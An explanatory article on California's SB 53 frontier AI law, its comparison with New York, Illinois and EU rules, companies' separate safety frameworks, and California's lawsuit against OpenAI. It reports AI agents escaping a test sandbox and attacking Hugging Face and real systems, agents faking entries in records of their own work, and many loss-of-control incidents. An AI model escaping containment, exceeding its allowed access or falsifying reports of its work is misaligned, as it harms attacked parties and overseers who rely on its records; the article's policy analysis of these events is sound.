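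The computing test is easy to apply, but it would miss a dangerous model that took less computing power to train. Legislators expected this problem, so they required California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

### What does a large developer have to publish?

SB 53 requires four kinds of documents, and the public sees only two of them.

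| Document | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially changed model, including summaries of its risk assessments | By the day of deployment | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
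| Report of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services or, for imminent danger, another suitable authority |

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of unreleased models, and the danger that a model used internally might get around oversight. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards should be. A company could arguably meet the requirement on outside evaluation by explaining that it seldom uses outside evaluators.

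The rule on changes is useful but slow. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had been in force and the change had counted as material, Anthropic would have had to justify it publicly, but could have waited until 22 days after the release. SB 53 also doesn't specify which version of a framework binds a company between a change and its publication.

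Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety if published. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it.

### Which accidents must a developer report?

SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident limits what the 15-day rule covers. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model but had not yet used it to hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophe and, under certain conditions, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

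KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack, because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm and happened during a safety evaluation. The first reason is right, but the second is less certain. SB 53 exempts deception from reporting only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. METR later found that some agents had faked entries in records of their own work. The state could argue that the faked entries were reportable deception, but it would also have to show that they demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

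The public might never learn whether a company has reported an incident, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without company names, but it will contain little if few incidents meet the definition.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that OpenAI had also asked the state to add rules to the law.

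### How large are the penalties?

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or making a prohibited false statement. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours, and the leading developers have far more revenue.

The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If a company ran a model for 90 days without a required safeguard, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 90 violations, with a maximum of $90 million. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported that penalties under SB 53 could run into the millions, depending on how serious a violation was and how long it lasted.

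Only the attorney general can seek these fines. The Midas Project could complain about OpenAI but could not sue it under SB 53, and neither could a company that an AI agent had attacked. Enforcement depends on one office with many other responsibilities and, until recently, little technical expertise in AI. Hirst and Hossain describe Attorney General Rob Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

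SB 53 also doesn't expressly allow a court to delay a model's release or order new safeguards. If a release is worth far more than the likely fine, a company could accept the fine as a business expense, although a finding that it had broken its own safety rules would also damage its reputation.

### How do New York, Illinois and the European Union differ?

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law, which The Paypers describes as similar to California's, mainly adds an annual audit from 2028. New York's law sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. The EU's approach differs more, because its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which sets its own legal requirements.

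| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

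For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $900 million. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act for these models, can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU market or withdraw it.

The Commission can also object to a framework that a company has followed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so the Commission can argue that a company's safeguards are too weak. California's attorney general can argue under SB 53 that a company broke its framework, left out a required subject or misled people, but cannot challenge a threshold just for being too lenient.

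A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. If the company then breaks a promise it made under the Code, it has not automatically violated the Act, but it loses some of that evidence and may have to show by other means that it complies.

Developers disagree about how American AI law should develop. According to Terms.Law (2026), Anthropic has supported increasingly strict state laws, most recently in Massachusetts, where it backed a requirement for leading companies to hire independent evaluators. OpenAI wants the states to converge on a single standard. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) had already recommended avoiding duplication between state rules and those of other democracies, such as the EU Code. A single standard would be cheaper to follow but would make it harder for one state to test a stricter rule.

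The state laws might not survive in their present form. A federal law could override SB 53, and Congress is considering a broad AI bill. Courts could also strike down parts of SB 53. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj describes xAI's legal challenge to another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. The trade secrets argument would be weaker against SB 53, which allows companies to redact trade secrets, but the forced speech argument could apply to any law that makes a company describe its own risks.

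### Whose reading of an unclear framework counts?

No court appears to have interpreted a safety framework under SB 53 yet, and the law contains no rule for doing so. SB 53 requires courts to interpret its own provisions "liberally" to achieve the law's purposes, but a company's framework is a separate document.

A developer would probably ask the court to consider what it had meant. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it said its misalignment safeguards were only for models with long-range autonomy. A court should be wary of this argument. If private intention were decisive, a company could explain almost any breach as a drafting mistake, and readers could not rely on what it had published.

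Critics would ask the court to read an unclear passage against the company that wrote it, as California courts do with contracts when nothing else settles the meaning. A framework is not a contract, but the company chose the words and could have clarified them. The main counterargument is that people should have fair notice of a rule before a court punishes them for breaking it. This is usually a strong argument, but it is less convincing when the company facing punishment wrote the rule.

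A court would most likely start with the ordinary meaning of the framework's words, read in context. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, this would have favored the critics, whose reading fit the text better than OpenAI's.

A developer that reasonably misreads its own framework can still violate the law. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework," with no exception for honest mistakes. It does excuse false or misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a court decided that OpenAI's framework was legally binding in February and that the critics had read it correctly. OpenAI could be liable for not having the safeguards, but not for announcing that it was confident it had complied. Its good faith might also persuade the court to impose a smaller fine.

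Rules that call for judgement would be much harder to enforce than rules that require a particular step. A judge deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks would have to decide how much risk was too much. There is no agreed standard for that, and company experts would testify that the safeguards were good enough. Most judges would probably ask whether the company had followed a serious process and reached a conclusion that a reasonable expert could accept.

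If staff had written in internal messages that they did not believe the safeguards were adequate, the company would struggle to show that it had described the safeguards in good faith.

### Why do companies keep a separate legal document?

A law that penalizes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to keep their most ambitious promises out of the document the law enforces. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is the company's framework for SB 53 and a public summary of its framework for the EU Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains a separate document.

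| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Dangers covered | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
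| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Covers internal deployment only "in some cases," with "appropriate" safeguards |
| A model at the highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable; no express instruction to halt |
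| Changes | No general promise to announce them | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

The legal document is broader in some ways. It covers much smaller disasters, and it restores nuclear weapons and manipulation, for which the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds. But several of its additions commit OpenAI to little. The company calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and says the same of its loss-of-control levels, apart from those for self-improvement. It also says only that it "may" ask outside experts for advice, so it could choose not to without breaking its word.

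The legal document has no clear equivalent of the two clauses that caused the most argument in 2026. It contains no rule that a particular cyber rating requires misalignment safeguards inside the company, and no instruction to halt development. If the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra arose again, OpenAI could argue that those clauses were voluntary.

OpenAI's definition of catastrophe also differs slightly from the law's. SB 53 covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while OpenAI mentions more than 50 "fatalities." An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 100 would meet the law's definition but not OpenAI's. The difference is probably careless drafting rather than a loophole, because OpenAI also states that its term "systemic risks" includes everything that counts as catastrophic under the California law.

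Anthropic also separates its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from its legal compliance frameworks. The RSP mainly covers threats to human existence or global stability, which are far larger than the legal threshold for a catastrophe. The RSP's promises about Risk Reports, outside reviews and delays are binding under SB 53 only if the compliance framework repeats them or a court decides that the RSP also counts as a framework.

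That second possibility has some support in the statute. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," which describes both the RSP and the Preparedness Framework well. The attorney general could argue that a company cannot avoid the law by giving one of its safety policies a different title. The company could answer that SB 53 requires "a" framework covering ten subjects, and that it has clearly identified that document. The company's answer fits the text slightly better, but a judge who read the law liberally might disagree.

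The separate documents clarify which promises a company accepts as legally binding. There is also a fair argument that companies would stop publishing ambitious goals if every one could lead to a fine. But on the disputed points, the separation weakens the duty to comply, because the more specific and demanding rules are the most likely to be treated as voluntary.

SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic announced that it had followed the RSP when its leaders knew it had not, the company could violate the law even if the RSP was voluntary.

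### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, after assuring the public that it controlled and monitored such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

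According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The counts alone don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. But if the figures are right, anyone who judged OpenAI's record by its public incident reports saw at most about a third of the incidents it knew about.

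The complaint's caption cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state seeks a fine under that law of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The other law covers public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights shared by a whole community. SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates a different statute.

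The older laws have practical advantages. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes the suit as an effort to make OpenAI change its practices. A court can order such changes under both older laws, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The state also does not have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident or that OpenAI's legal framework covered a research model it never meant to release. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so it does not prevent a case like this.

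The fines could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once per defendant, the total for the two defendants would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication in consumer cases, which could produce a far higher figure for a company with as many users as OpenAI. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

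Under the older laws, the public's reading of a safety promise can also matter more than the developer's. A statement can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive members of the public, whatever the company meant by it. If OpenAI told people that it tested models in secure conditions with constant monitoring, a court would ask how an ordinary reader would understand that. Critics would fare better under this test than in an argument over a table in the Preparedness Framework. Breaching an unpublished policy is different because the public never relied on it, but the breach could help show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

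The public nuisance claim is less predictable. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company, however serious, did not interfere with a right the public shares, and that it has since fixed the problem. The state answers that any system connected to the internet could be at risk next time. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospitals and financial institutions.

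OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He is partly right, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. But this doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own practices. Pusateri also pointed to stronger safeguards, a new process for identifying misaligned behavior, and the technical and independent reports on the attack.

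The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later. The state alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the complaint describes OpenAI's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

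Other states can investigate in the same way, even without a law like SB 53. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), for example, demands information from OpenAI under the state's general law against deceptive trade practices.

If California's case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. That could produce evidence of how staff reached their decisions, which METR's investigation did not cover. The public might still not see that evidence, because a judge can seal confidential records and the two sides could settle before trial.
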